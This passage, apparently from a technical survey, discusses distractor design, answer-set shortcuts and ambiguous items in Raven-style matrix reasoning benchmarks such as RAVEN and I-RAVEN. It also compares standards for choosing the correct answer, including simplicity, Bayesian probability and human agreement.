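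Some solvers' scores hardly fell, or even rose. SCL, which is also a trained network that chooses among options, went from 95.1% to 85.7% in Shi and colleagues' test, so it must have learned a good deal about the matrices even though a shortcut was available. Xu and colleagues' system couldn't have learned the shortcut, because it uses trained networks only to recognise the figures. Its reasoning part, which is untrained, puts each option into the gap and counts the patterns that all three rows then share.

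PrAE works out the missing panel before it compares the options, so a shortcut helps it less. Shi and colleagues found that solvers of this kind usually score higher on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. They suggest that the balanced distractors may be easier to rule out, as the partial-knowledge calculation would predict.

The clearest evidence for this comes from Kwiatkowski and Krawiec, who trained nine models to predict the attributes of the missing panel from the rest of the matrix. A fixed procedure then picked the option closest to the prediction, so the models never learned to choose among options. Seven of the nine models scored higher on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN, and the other two, which were the best models, lost less than two points.

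The weakest predictor got every relevant attribute of the missing panel right in only 1.5% of the items, yet it scored 17.8% on RAVEN and 45.4% on I-RAVEN. The two datasets have the same matrices and correct answers, and the model made the same predictions on both, so the difference of almost 28 points comes entirely from the wrong options.

This result also affects how to read the lower scores in the table. CoPINet's 46.1% on I-RAVEN does not depend on RAVEN's shortcut, but it does not necessarily mean that the network fully worked out 46% of the items, because a model that almost never fully works out an item can get practically the same score.

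Benny and colleagues' results also suggest that RAVEN's original distractors are harder than RAVEN-FAIR's for solvers that can't use the shortcut of comparing options. They tested five networks that can't use it because they score each option separately, and all five did better on RAVEN-FAIR than on RAVEN. A standard image-recognition network, for example, scored 58.3% on RAVEN-FAIR and 40.4% on RAVEN.

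### Distractors and human errors

So far, a distractor has been an altered key. Raven's own distractors are more varied, and some of them match particular mistakes that people make. Kunda and colleagues combined the descriptions in two of the test's manuals into four types of error. Applied to the item with the answer (3,1,7), they look like this:

- *Repetition.* The solver picks a copy of a panel next to the gap, such as (6,3,1), which is directly above it.
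- *Difference.* The solver picks an option that stands out from the rest, such as a blank panel or one with a shape found nowhere else.
- *Wrong principle.* The solver picks a panel that copies or combines other parts of the matrix according to a mistaken rule. The top-left panel, (3,5,5), would be an example.
- *Incomplete correlate.* The solver picks an option that is almost right, such as (3,1,5).

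Every distractor in the star set is an incomplete correlate, because it differs from the key in one attribute. One of them, (4,1,7), is also a repetition, because it copies the panel to the left of the gap. Kunda and colleagues found the same overlap when they classified all 372 distractors in Raven's Standard test. They could describe 130 of them both by their relation to the matrix or the other options and by their relation to the key. They classified these by a fixed order of priority, with repetition first because they considered copying a neighbouring panel simpler than nearly solving the item.

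Neither of the two answer sets for this item includes a copy of the panel above the gap, so a solver who tends to repeat that panel could not make that mistake here. A generator can produce distractors for a wider range of mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe the Sandia Matrix Generator, which imitates Raven's Standard test. Its distractors may copy or alter a panel in the matrix, alter the key or another distractor, combine features from the matrix, or introduce new features.

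The kinds of distractor on offer also affect which errors people appear to make. In one of Raven's items, every distractor is of the difference type, so every error on it is a difference error, whatever the solver was thinking. Kunda and colleagues therefore compare a group's errors with those of someone who guesses at random among the distractors. For each error type *t*, they calculate

*D*ₜ = Σᵢ (*g*ₜᵢ − *g*ᵢ*p*ₜᵢ) / Σᵢ *g*ᵢ

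Here *g*ᵢ is the number of errors the group made on item *i*, *g*ₜᵢ is the number of those errors of type *t*, and *p*ₜᵢ is the share of the item's distractors of that type. A positive result means the group made this type of error more often than it would have by guessing at random.

They tried the method on ASTI, a program that solves Raven's items by manipulating images and gets 50 of the 60 Standard items right. Ten errors were too few to analyse, so they switched off parts of the program in different combinations and tested 96 versions. These made more repetition errors than random guessing would, and fewer difference errors. The program builds its prediction from panels next to the gap and picks the option most similar to that prediction, so its failed predictions often resemble one of those panels. This error pattern would not have been visible in the total score. Typically developing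 adults, by contrast, made about 7% fewer repetition errors than expected.

Other studies suggest that more able people make different mistakes, not just fewer. Kunda and colleagues summarise 21 earlier studies of errors on Raven's tests. Forbes found in 1964 that more than half the errors of people with average or higher ability were incomplete correlates. In a 1994 study of 1,655 children by Vodegel Matzen and colleagues, repetition errors were relatively more common among low scorers. Babcock corrected for the mix of distractors and reported in 2002 that adults of medium and high ability mostly chose incomplete correlates, while those of low ability had no clear preference. But in 1963 Sigel found no relation between children's error patterns and their total scores. Many of the studies didn't correct for how often each type of distractor appears.

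If the choice of distractor depends on ability, wrong answers also provide information about ability. Forthmann, Förster and colleagues (2020), in *How Much g Is in the Distractor?*, discuss *nested logit models*, which use this information. The model first estimates how likely a person of a given ability is to solve the item. For people who fail, it then estimates how likely they are to choose each distractor, again depending on ability. This makes the test more precise for people with low scores, because they give many wrong answers.

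Such models need large samples, so Forthmann and colleagues looked for a simpler way to find useful distractors in a trial with 100 or 200 people. It isn't enough to check whether able people choose a distractor less often than others. They nearly always will, because they solve the item more often. The comparison has to be among people who got the item wrong. One measure sorts these people by ability group and by the distractor they chose:

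ω = √(χ² / *N*)

*N* is the number of people who got the item wrong, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if ability made no difference to the choice. Suppose 50 low scorers and 50 high scorers miss an item with two distractors. If 35 of the low scorers choose the first distractor and 35 of the high scorers choose the second, χ² is 16 and ω is 0.4. If both groups split the same way, ω is zero.

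In simulations, Forthmann and colleagues found that 0.30 was a better threshold for identifying useful items than 0.10 or 0.50. Another measure, the canonical correlation between test performance and distractor choice, detected useful distractors more reliably. They also mention a common rule of thumb that a distractor needs revising if fewer than 5% of people choose it.

Wrong answers on generated items can also be informative, because the program specifies exactly how each distractor differs from the key. In the balanced set for (3,1,7), the distractor (7,1,7) is wrong only in the first number, while (7,2,5) is wrong in all three. A single choice may be a guess, but a solver that keeps choosing distractors that are wrong in the same attribute probably has trouble seeing that attribute or finding its rule.

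## Finding items with more than one defensible answer

A generator makes a distractor by breaking a rule it used to build the matrix. The distractor may still fit all eight panels under some other rule, and a solver who picks it for that reason scores zero despite reasoning well. How often this happens depends on the matrix, the answer set and what counts as a rule.

### Three ways to have several answers

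A matrix can fit rival rules. Suppose one attribute has the values (1,2,3) in the first row, (1,2,3) in the second and (2,3,?) in the third. At least three rules fit all the numbers shown:

- If the values go up by 1 at each step, the missing value is 4.
- If the third value is the sum of the first two, it is 5.
- If every row contains the same three values, it is 1.

This is true of the matrix alone, but the item becomes ambiguous only if the answer set contains a rival answer. If the options show 4 and 8 for this attribute, a solver who tries the sum gets 5, doesn't find it, and has to look for another rule. If they show 4 and 5, both answers are defensible, but the answer key counts one as wrong.

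Several pictures can also show the same answer. In RAVEN, for example, no rule applies to the rotation of the figures, so a panel with the correct triangle is correct whichever way the triangle points. Such pictures follow the same rules, not rival ones, and differ only in attributes that no rule governs.

Whether a matrix fits more than one rule can depend on the rules' exact definitions. Camposampiero and colleagues define I-RAVEN's distribution of three values as a rule in which the values move one place along from each row to the next. The first two rows of the example are identical, so they break that rule, and 1 is not an answer under it. PGM's version, the consistent union, ignores the order of the values, so 1 fits. PGM also includes progression, so two of its rules can give different answers for this matrix.

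PGM's progression rule is also loose, because Barrett and colleagues require only that the values strictly increase. Taken literally, this allows any value above 3 in the gap, including 4 and 5. Their program avoids creating extra relations among the attributes that have no rule, but they don't describe a similar check for a second rule on an attribute that already has one.

Rules can overlap because, as Yang and colleagues point out, Wang and Su's three kinds of relation are nested. Any rule that derives each panel from the one before can also be written as a rule that combines the first two panels into the third, and any rule of that kind is also a condition on all three panels. For instance, the progression 1, 2, 3 also fits the rule "twice the second value minus the first". Both rules give 4 in the third row, after 2 and 3, so this overlap doesn't change the answer. But adding the first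 two values also fits 1, 2, 3, and in the third row it gives 5.

### How often chance produces a clash

A small calculation gives a feel for the numbers. It is only an illustration, since it covers a single attribute and a few pairs of rules. Suppose the attribute can take the values 0 to 9 and the generator picks each row of a progression at random, roughly as Camposampiero and colleagues' program does. With steps of +1, a row can start anywhere from 0 to 7, so there are eight possible rows. A row that starts with *a* is also a sum only if

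*a* + (*a* + 1) = *a* + 2

which is true only for *a* = 1. Both full rows are therefore (1,2,3) once in 8 × 8 = 64 matrices.

The two rules must then give different answers for the third row. If the row starts with *a*, the progression gives *a* + 2 and the sum gives 2*a* + 1. The sum stays within the range when *a* is from 0 to 4, but both rules give the same answer when *a* is 1, which leaves four of the eight possible rows, those starting with 0, 2, 3 or 4. Two different answers are therefore possible in 1/64 × 1/2 = 1/128 of such matrices, or about 0.8%.

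Most of these matrices would still make sound multiple-choice items, because the rival answer is not among the options. I-RAVEN's balanced answer sets contain only one alternative value for an attribute. If the generator draws it at random from the nine other values, it picks the rival answer one time in nine, and fewer than 0.1% of the items are ambiguous. A star-shaped answer set may contain three alternative values for the same attribute, which triples the share of ambiguous items to about 0.26%, and longer answer sets can raise it further.

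The rules clash more often with other steps. With steps of −2, the rival rule is that the third value equals the first minus the second. It fits only when both full rows are (6,4,2), which happens in one of 36 matrices. The two rules then give different answers for five of the six possible third rows, so they clash in 2.3% of matrices with this step. The average over steps of +1, −1, +2 and −2 is about 1.5%.

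The number of possible values has a much larger effect. A progression clashes with "the same three values in each row" if the first two rows are identical and the third starts one step further along. When there are *n* possible rows, the probability of this is (*n* − 1)/*n*³. The table gives the share of matrices with a clash for progressions in steps of +1:

| Rival rule | 5 values | 10 values | 1,000 values |
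|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two | 3.7% | 0.8% | About 1 in 2 million |
| Same three values in each row | 7.4% | 1.4% | About 1 in 1 million |

The clash almost disappears with 1,000 values, and Camposampiero and colleagues rely on the same effect when they add random attributes to their items. But RAVEN has only five shapes. If its repaired version offers one of the other four as the alternative, about 1.9% of items with a one-step progression in shape would contain the rival answer.

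### A solver that can end in a tie

Most solvers can't show that an item is ambiguous. A network such as WReN gives each option a score with many decimal places, so there is almost always a single highest score. *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning* (Shi, Li and Xue, 2024) describes RAISE, a system that estimates how well each of its learned rules suits each attribute. But it then selects one rule per attribute and builds a single answer from those rules, so the answer doesn't show whether another rule fit almost as well.

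The solver that Xu and colleagues built scores options by counting, which means that two options can tie exactly. It first describes every panel by the number of figures and by the position, shape, size and colour of each one. It stores these descriptions as algebraic objects called ideals and breaks them down into simpler parts, much as one factorises whole numbers to find the factors they share. In this way it looks for four kinds of pattern in a row:

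- The values of an attribute are the same in every panel.
- The row as a whole contains a particular set of values, spread over its panels.
- Each value lies a fixed number of steps after the previous one in an ordered list.
- The values in the first two panels add up to the third, or their difference equals it.

Only patterns that occur in both full rows count, and the option that carries the most of them into the third row wins.

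In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, every panel has two figures side by side, and the two complete rows share 13 patterns. One pattern is that the left-hand figures in a row are a square, a pentagon and a circle in some order. The third row already has a circle and a square on the left, so the missing left-hand figure is a pentagon. Another pattern is that the right-hand figure moves one step along the list of shapes from panel to panel. The third row has a pentagon and then a hexagon on the right, so the missing right-hand figure is a circle, the next shape on the list. One of the 13 patterns, that all figures in a row are the same size, fails in the third row because the right-hand figures are larger than the left-hand ones. The right answer fits the other 12.

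I-RAVEN is designed to give each attribute at most one rule. The solver is not limited to one rule per attribute, so it counts every pattern it finds, including accidental ones.

### Two published items with tied options

Xu and colleagues report that their solver gave several options the same top score on some items. In one of the two examples they print, options *d* and *g* tie. Both full rows show circles, then hexagons, then pentagons. I-RAVEN orders its shapes as triangle, square, pentagon, hexagon and circle, so the shapes move one step back in this order at each panel. Option *g*, the keyed answer, continues this progression, while option *d* gives the last row the same three shapes as the other rows.

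The two rules can disagree only if the third row starts with a hexagon and a pentagon. The progression rule then gives a square, and the set rule gives a circle. With the shapes numbered from 1 to 5, the rows are (5,4,3), (5,4,3) and (4,3,?), and the two answers are 2 and 5. This is the same conflict as the earlier one between 4 and 1, except that the progression decreases instead of increasing.

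A check that used only I-RAVEN's rules, like the one RAVEN's creators ran, would miss this tie. I-RAVEN's rule for distributing three values would have shifted the shapes one place in the second row, but here the first two rows are the same.

In the other example, options *b* and *h* tie, and I-RAVEN's makers never listed the rival pattern. The numbers of figures in the first two panels of each row add up to the number in the third, which gives the answer in the key, *h*. But the solver also detected that, roughly, every panel has one or two figures, and *b* continues that pattern. The same thing would happen in a matrix with 1, 1 and 2 figures in each of the first two rows and a third row starting with 1 and 2. The sum rule would then require three figures in the missing panel, while the other pattern would allow one or two.

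Xu and colleagues call this second pattern very natural to humans. It is less specific than the sum because it allows two numbers. Whether that makes *b* the weaker answer depends on how one ranks the rules that fit.

The solver can't avoid such ties by ignoring sets of values, because the part that detects them is also needed to solve the intended items. When Xu and colleagues switched it off, accuracy on I-RAVEN fell from 93.2% to 59.0%, a larger drop than when they switched off the part for any of the other three kinds of pattern.

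### How many items could be tied

Two examples show that I-RAVEN contains ambiguous items, but not how common they are. Xu and colleagues do not report the number of ties, either in the main text or in the appendix on their experiments, but their scoring method sets an upper limit on it. When *n* options tie for the top score, the solver gets 1/*n* of a point, so it loses half a point on a two-way tie and more on a larger one. The solver lost 6.8% of the points in total, so at most 13.6% of the items could have ended in a tie, even if every loss came from a two-way tie.

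The same calculation for each layout is more informative:

| Layout | Score | Highest possible share of ties |
|---|---|---|
| One centred figure | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| Two figures side by side | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| Two figures one above the other | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| One figure inside another | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 2×2 grid | 89.6% | 20.8% |
| 3×3 grid | 89.7% | 20.6% |
| 2×2 grid inside a larger figure | 74.7% | 50.6% |

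Ties are rare in the four layouts without a grid, which agrees with the estimate for shapes. If the generator chooses evenly among the three rules for shape and among the four possible steps, one item in six has a one-step progression in shape. About 0.3% of the items with one centred figure would then have the rival answer, well under the limit of 1.0%.

For the grids, the limit is too high to be informative. Poor perception doesn't explain the lower scores there. The solver read all 32,000 panels of the 2×2 grid items correctly, including the answer options, yet it scored 99.6% on items with one figure inside another despite misreading about a quarter of their panels. The points lost on the 2×2 grid must therefore come from the pattern counting, which either produced a tie or favoured a wrong option. The published scores don't show how often each happened. Grids leave more room for accidental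 patterns because the figures can vary in number and position and some of their attributes can be random.

A tie is also not quite the same as an ambiguous item. The solver may score two options equally because it fails to detect a pattern that would have separated them. It may also score the keyed answer above a rival that matches one fewer pattern, even though the rival also completes the matrix under a rule that fits. The limits in the table therefore apply to ties and not strictly to ambiguous items.

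### Several pictures of the same answer

Xu and colleagues' solver can also construct the missing panel without seeing any options. It finds the patterns shared by the first two rows, discards those that conflict with the third, and uses the rest to work out the panel. If two patterns give different values for an attribute, it picks one at random, so a rival rule can change its answer even when no option contains the value that rule gives.

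To score these panels, Xu and colleagues compare each one with the key. They pair up the figures that occupy the same position and calculate what share of four attributes (position, shape, colour and size) each pair has in common. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of pairs plus the number of unpaired figures in either panel. Suppose the solver draws three figures and the key has two, both in positions that the solver also used. If one pair matches on all four attributes and the other on three, the similarity is

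(1 + 0.75) / 3 ≈ 58%

The average similarity was 67.7%, but this is not the share of items the solver got right, because a panel can differ from the key and still be correct. Suppose the rules require only that the missing panel have three triangles of a certain size and shade in a 3×3 grid. The triangles can be placed in 84 ways. If each triangle can also point in any of eight directions, the key is only one of 84 × 8³ = 43,008 correct pictures.

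Xu and colleagues leave rotation out of the comparison, but they still compare position, colour and size in the grid layouts, where these attributes may be random. If the solver drew the three triangles in three places that are empty in the key, no figures would pair up and the similarity would be zero, even though the answer would be valid. Xu and colleagues suggest that this randomness could explain why the similarity is lower than the solver's 93.2% accuracy at choosing an option.

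The solver also made real mistakes. It processed one position at a time, so it often constructed only part of the answer in the grids, where the occupied positions can change from panel to panel. In the layouts without a grid, the panels it constructed were missing little besides the rotation. The 67.7% figure therefore includes both incomplete answers and complete ones that look different from the key.

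*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* handles this problem more directly in its text items, where each cell contains a string of characters. When a model has to write the missing string, a program checks it against the stored rules and accepts any string that satisfies all of them. Models are therefore not penalized for differing from the key in irrelevant ways, but an answer that follows a rival rule still counts as wrong.

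### Why breaking an intended rule is not enough

The same benchmark has a multiple-choice version, in which a program makes the distractors by altering the key. For example, it may swap two characters in a sorted string or change the first character to a forbidden type. The program guarantees that every distractor breaks at least one of the rules behind the matrix, and the benchmark's makers say this ensures a unique solution.

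The guarantee rules out distractors that differ from the key only in irrelevant attributes, because they would satisfy all the rules and the program would reject them. But it can't rule out rival answers, because a rival answer always breaks an intended rule. If it broke none, it would be another version of the key. In the example with (1,2,3), (1,2,3) and (2,3,?), 5 is defensible as the sum of 2 and 3, but it breaks the intended progression, so it would pass the test for a distractor.

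The program also looks for some unplanned rules, called leaks. For example, a row rule and a column rule may together force every cell to contain only digits, and the program then adds "only digits" to the requirements for the missing cell. But it derives leaks from the rules before it writes any strings, so it misses patterns that arise by chance from the characters themselves. Many such patterns are possible, because a string has a length, an order, and a number of vowels, capitals and different characters.

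An answer that breaks an item's stored rules may still come from sound reasoning. In one item, the missing string needed five lower-case vowels and four capitals. GPT-5 wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which the benchmark lists as an error because it has four capitals but only four lower-case vowels. GPT-5 had concluded that the third column needed six vowels, and its string does have six if capital vowels are counted. To tell whether its reasoning was wrong, one would also have to check whether its pattern holds in all the strings shown.

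In another item, Gemini 3 Pro suggested that the string lengths followed something like an arithmetic progression, with 6, 10 and 13 in one row and 6, 9 and 12 in the next. The first row doesn't fit this pattern, since its steps are 4 and 3. A program could test both proposals in the same way and separate plain mistakes from possible rival rules.

### Checking a set of items

A fuller check solves every item with many rules, whether or not the generator used them, and flags those with more than one answer. It has four steps:

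1. Write down a wide list of rules.
2. Test each rule on the panels shown, and record what the rules that fit predict for the gap.
3. Flag every item in which these predictions support more than one option.
4. Show the flagged items to people.

*Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 kinds of rule from earlier research, which would be a good start for the list. Seven are logical, such as AND, XOR and taking one figure away from another. Six concern visible changes, such as movement, rotation or a new outline. Two are quantitative progressions, and two distribute a set of values over a row. Each can run along the rows, down the columns or along either diagonal, which makes 68 combinations of rule and direction.

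The list also needs looser versions of these rules, such as a set of values in any order, because strict definitions would miss the tie between *d* and *g*. It should also include weak patterns like "every panel has one or two figures", which a solver may notice even though nobody would use them to build a matrix.

For each attribute, the program then keeps every rule that fits all the panels shown, including the two in the third row, and records the value that the rule gives for the gap. In the example, it would record 4, 5 and 1. An option is a candidate answer if, for every attribute that follows a rule, it has one of the recorded values. Two candidates that differ only in irrelevant attributes are duplicates of one answer, and the program should report them separately.

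Computing time should not be an obstacle. Xu and colleagues' solver needed seven hours for 14,000 items on a single 16-core processor, or about two seconds per item.

In the item worked through earlier, whose answer is (3,1,7), every rule that fits gives 3, 1 and 7 if the list contains only I-RAVEN's four rules and the looser rule about sets of values, whether applied along the rows or down the columns. If the list also includes a loose progression, in which the values only have to fall, the second number could be anything below 3, because it runs 5, 3, 1 down the first two columns and starts 5, 3 in the last. The program would then flag the item, because its balanced answer set also contains (3,2,7).

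Few people would call that item ambiguous, because the second number is constant in every row. A wide list will produce many such false alarms, so the last step needs people. They should see the flagged items mixed with others, without knowing which are flagged, and give a reason for each answer. If some of them choose the rival answer for a reason that fits all the panels, the test-maker can drop the item or change the options. In a balanced answer set, four of the eight options contain the rival value, so changing the options means replacing that value in all four.

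A matrix that fits a rival rule may also pass because the rival answer isn't among its options. The test-maker should record such matrices, since they can become ambiguous if somebody writes new options and can penalise good reasoning if solvers have to construct the answer.

The reasons people give for wrong answers to the unflagged items are also useful, because they can reveal rules missing from the list. The list will never be complete. In the example, one could multiply the first two values and add 1, which gives 3 in both full rows and 7 in the third. The test-maker can reasonably stop at the rules people come up with unprompted.

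## Deciding which answer counts when several fit

When checking shows that an item has several defensible answers, someone still has to decide which to count as right. The panels alone don't determine this, because any finite pattern can be continued in more than one way. Barrett and colleagues concede that one can find a reason for any option, and conclude that the solver must weigh the possible justifications and pick the answer with the strongest justification.

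The rows (1,2,3), (1,2,3) and (2,3,?) from the previous section show how easy it is to find reasons. A single formula can justify any value *v* in the gap:

third value = 3 + (*v* − 3) × (first value − 1)

The first value is 1 in both full rows, so the last bracket is zero and the formula gives 3 for any *v*. In the third row, it gives *v*. The formula simplifies to "the first value plus 2" when *v* = 4, and to "six times the first value, minus 3" when *v* = 9.

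Ludwig Wittgenstein made the same point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who learns to add 2 and, after reaching 1000, writes 1004 and 1008, believing this is how to go on. Nelson Goodman's example, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined later.

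An answer key therefore needs some standard beyond fitting the panels. The correct answer could be the one that follows from the test-maker's rule, from the simplest explanation or from the most probable rule, or it could be the one competent people agree on.

### The test-maker's own rule

In generated datasets, the correct answer is the one that fits the rule the program recorded. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) reports that all the datasets it describes share a default setup in which one option preserves all the rules and the others satisfy fewer or none. These rules are the ones the generator used. This standard is easy to apply because the program that draws the matrix can also output the answer key.

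But different rules can produce the same panels. A generator of progressions, a generator of sums and a generator of shared sets could each produce the example above, and their keys would be 4, 5 and 1, respectively. The solver would see the same pictures each time, so even good reasoning could not get all three items right. The standard is fairer to a solver that knows which rules the generator uses, which a network can learn by training on the generator's items.

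Test-makers can also be wrong. *Pyramid Power* (Wainer, 1981) examines a mathematics item on the PSAT, a preliminary version of an American college admission test, for which the test-makers had keyed a wrong answer. In mathematics one can prove that a key is wrong, but if the intended rule is the only standard for a matrix item, nobody can show that its key is wrong unless the program misapplied the rule.

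### The simplest explanation

Barrett and colleagues say the right answer tends to be the one with the simplest justification "using the basic relations underlying the matrices". How simple a justification is depends on which relations one treats as basic.

*Description length*, the number of bits needed to state a rule, makes this precise. Choosing among *n* equally likely alternatives takes log₂ *n* bits. Suppose a language has three families of rule: progressions, sums and shared sets. Naming the family takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Choosing a progression's step (+1, −1, +2 or −2) takes another 2 bits, choosing a sum's sign (plus or minus) takes 1, and choosing a shared set from the 120 possible sets of three different values from 0 to 9 takes 6.9. The totals are 3.6 bits for the progression, 2.6 for the sum and 8.5 for the shared set, so the sum is the simplest rule and the answer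 is 5.

A small change to the language changes this result. If each step, each sign and the shared set has its own name, making seven names in all, then "+1" and "plus" both take log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits, and the answers 4 and 5 tie. A language with an especially short word for counting upwards would favour 4.

The general version of this measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, define it as the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a machine *U* print the string *x*:

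*K*ᵤ(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

The machine serves as the language. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so the complexities that two machines assign to the same string differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of that program. This constant hardly matters for a long string, but an attribute in a matrix has only eight visible values, so the constant can easily exceed the difference in complexity between two rules. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, points out that turning complexities into probabilities makes the problem worse, because the shortest patterns then receive most of the weight.

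One response is to base the language on human thinking. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* restricts the search for short descriptions to computations that a resource-limited model of human cognition can carry out. The resulting program solved 28 of 38 number series from an IQ test, more than the average person. The mathematical programs Maple and Mathematica solved nine each, and WolframAlpha solved 12. The result suggests that a language modelled on people helps to predict which answers IQ test writers count as right. It is weaker evidence that the language itself caused the higher score, because the other programs were general mathematical tools.

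Another response is to reject items in which the simplest explanation is only slightly simpler than the next. Hernández-Orallo's original C-test, from 1998, consists of letter series such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g because two series are interleaved, one running forwards from a in steps of two and the other backwards from a. Each item had to have a shortest pattern with no rival of similar length, a requirement that Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, calls *unquestionability*. The series a, b, b, c, c fails it because two descriptions of about equal length give different answers. If the *n*th letter appears *n* times, the next letter is c, but if a appears once and every later letter twice, the next letter is d.

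The 2026 paper applies the requirement to a new test in which the patterns are short English descriptions, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A language model measures the cost of each description in bits, with likelier wording costing less. A series is unquestionable after *L* terms if every description that

- reproduces those *L* terms, and
- costs at most δ bits more than the cheapest description of the series

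also gives the same next terms. The margin δ is the cost of the cheapest exception clause, such as "except Croatia". Without some such limit no series would ever pass, because one can always keep the rule and add an exception for the next term.

Of 107 valid series, 71, 76 or 80 met the requirement, depending on which of three language models scored the descriptions. About a quarter to a third were therefore questionable, even though each came from a definite rule. A fourth language model proposed the rival descriptions, so a series that passed could still have a competitive rival that this model didn't find.

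Hernández-Orallo criticises another recent test for lacking this requirement. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-ended test meant to avoid relying on expected answers, but Hernández-Orallo thinks its sequences allow rival continuations.

A test-maker can usually fix an ambiguous series by showing more terms until the competing rules no longer fit. A 3×3 matrix has no room for more terms, but the test-maker can change a row. If the second row of the example is (4,5,6) instead of (1,2,3), the sum rule and the shared-set rule both fail, and the formula at the start of this discussion fits only when *v* is 4.

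### The most probable rule

Counting the bits in a rule ignores how well the rule predicts the panels. A loose rule can be short and still make the observed rows a strange coincidence. Bayes' theorem takes both into account:

P(rule | panels) ∝ P(rule) × P(panels | rule)

The first factor on the right is the *prior*, the probability of the rule before one looks at the panels. The second is the probability that the rule would produce these panels.

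For the example, suppose that the three families are equally likely, that the values run from 0 to 9, and that a generator chooses every detail at random. A progression takes one of four steps, and with a step of +1 each row can start at any of eight values. A sum takes one of two signs, and with a plus sign 55 pairs of values have a sum of 9 or less. A shared set is one of 120, and each row shows it in one of six orders. The first two values of the third row are enough to identify the whole row under each rule, so all three rows count:

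| Rule | Probability of these panels | Answer | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 1/4 × (1/8)³ = 1/2,048 | 4 | 92% |
| Shared set | 1/120 × (1/6)³ = 1/25,920 | 1 | 7% |
| Sum | 1/2 × (1/55)³ = 1/332,750 | 5 | 0.6% |

The sum was the shortest rule, but it comes last here because it allows so many rows. Out of 55 possible rows, it would have had to produce (1,2,3) twice and then another row that starts with two consecutive numbers. The combined length of the rule and the panels gives the same order as the table: 12.6 bits for the progression, 16.2 for the shared set and 19.9 for the sum.

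The same method breaks the tie between options *d* and *g* in the item that Xu and colleagues published. With five shapes, a one-step progression has three possible rows, and a shared set is one of ten possible sets. If sums don't apply to shapes and the other assumptions stay the same, the progression is 20 times as probable as the shared set, and the keyed option *g* has a probability of 95%.

These figures depend on the assumptions. In the numerical example, 1 becomes the most probable answer if shared sets are more than about 13 times as common as progressions. For 5 to be the most probable, sums would have to be more than 162 times as common as progressions.

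The definition of a rule can matter even more than its prior. With values from 0 to 9, PGM's loose progression allows 120 rows, six of which start with 2 and 3. If this rule replaces the fixed-step progression and the three families keep equal priors, the probability that the answer is 4 falls from 92% to about 1%, while the probability of 1 rises to 86% and that of 5 to 8%.

In this version two rules give 5, the sum and one of the loose progressions, so 5 is more probable than either rule alone. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe distinguish *induction*, which means finding the most plausible explanation, from *prediction*, which can combine several. Test-takers have to supply only the missing panel, which is a reason to score the most probable answer as correct, even in the unusual case where the most probable rule gives a different one.

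A test-maker who knows how often the generator uses each rule can use those frequencies as the priors, but the most probable answer will sometimes differ from the one the generator recorded. Under the assumptions in the table, even a solver who knew everything about the generator and always chose 4 would miss the recorded answer in about 8% of matrices that look like this one.

### What competent people agree on

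A test-maker can also give the item to people who are good at such puzzles and mark the answer most of them choose as correct. This method requires no formal language or priors, and it reflects which patterns people find natural; in the example, nobody would choose 9 because it is six times 2 minus 3.

Agreement is a poor way to find mistakes. Wainer analysed the answers of almost 830,000 people to the wrongly keyed PSAT item and found that even detailed statistics would not have revealed the error. *Was There One Distractor Too Many?* (Wainer, Wadkins and Rogers, 1983) studied an SAT item about a rolling circle, using data from more than 100,000 people. The answer depended on a frame of reference that the item didn't specify, but almost nobody noticed.

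An ambiguity that almost nobody notices arguably does little harm in a test for people, but the same item may unfairly penalize a machine that answers according to the less common reading. Choosing the judges can also be circular. If the test-maker picks people who scored high on similar tests, those people have already shown that they tend to agree with earlier answer keys.

In practice, the standards work better together. The test-maker can treat the intended rule as a proposal and keep the item only if the shortest rule, the most probable rule and a group of people all give the same answer. The original example fails this check because the shortest rule gives 5 and the most probable rule gives 4. Changing the example's second row is easier than deciding which standard should take priority.

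### A case against one right way of seeing

In *Unicode Analogies*, Spratley, Ehinger and Miller (2023) object to the assumption, implicit in datasets such as PGM and RAVEN, that there is one correct way to divide a picture into objects and attributes. They call this view *objectivist* and argue that human perception is more flexible. What people see depends on the picture's context and on what they are trying to do. A child, for example, may see a tree stump surrounded by mushrooms as a dining table for small creatures.

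Their items use characters from the world's writing systems instead of simple shapes. Each item has two rows of three panels, with the last panel missing and four options for filling it. A character has many features, such as its size, the number of dashes in it and whether its outline is closed, and only the other panels show which one matters. The program can't identify these features itself, so the first author labelled more than 2,500 characters by hand, with an average of 2.8 features each.

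If two people can see the same panels differently and each find a rule, it is hard to defend counting only one answer as correct. Spratley and colleagues still give every item one correct option, and their program rejects a distractor if, according to the labels, it completes an unintended rule. They admit they can't guarantee that each item has exactly one valid answer. With so few labels per character, a person may well notice a feature the labels leave out.

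Thirty people with graduate degrees averaged 55.5% on these items, where guessing would average 25%. The best network scored 31.1%. Some of the other 44.5% of human answers may be mistakes, and others may follow rules that the labels don't cover. We can't tell which are which without knowing the participants' reasons.

Spratley and colleagues also selected the half of the item types on which people were furthest ahead of a network. On these, people scored 71.9% and the network 31.7%. The researchers suggest that this selection also improves item quality, assuming that human accuracy shows how intuitive an item is. This applies the agreement standard to whole item types. But because the item types were chosen for their large gaps, the 40-point difference overstates the gap between people and networks on such puzzles in general.

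### Comparing the options with each other

If two options fit and one fits better, a solver that judges each option only as right or wrong may accept both. To avoid this, Tomaszewska, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2022) compare options in pairs in *Duel-based Deep Learning system for solving IQ tests*. They assume the correct answer is the one with the simpler explanation.

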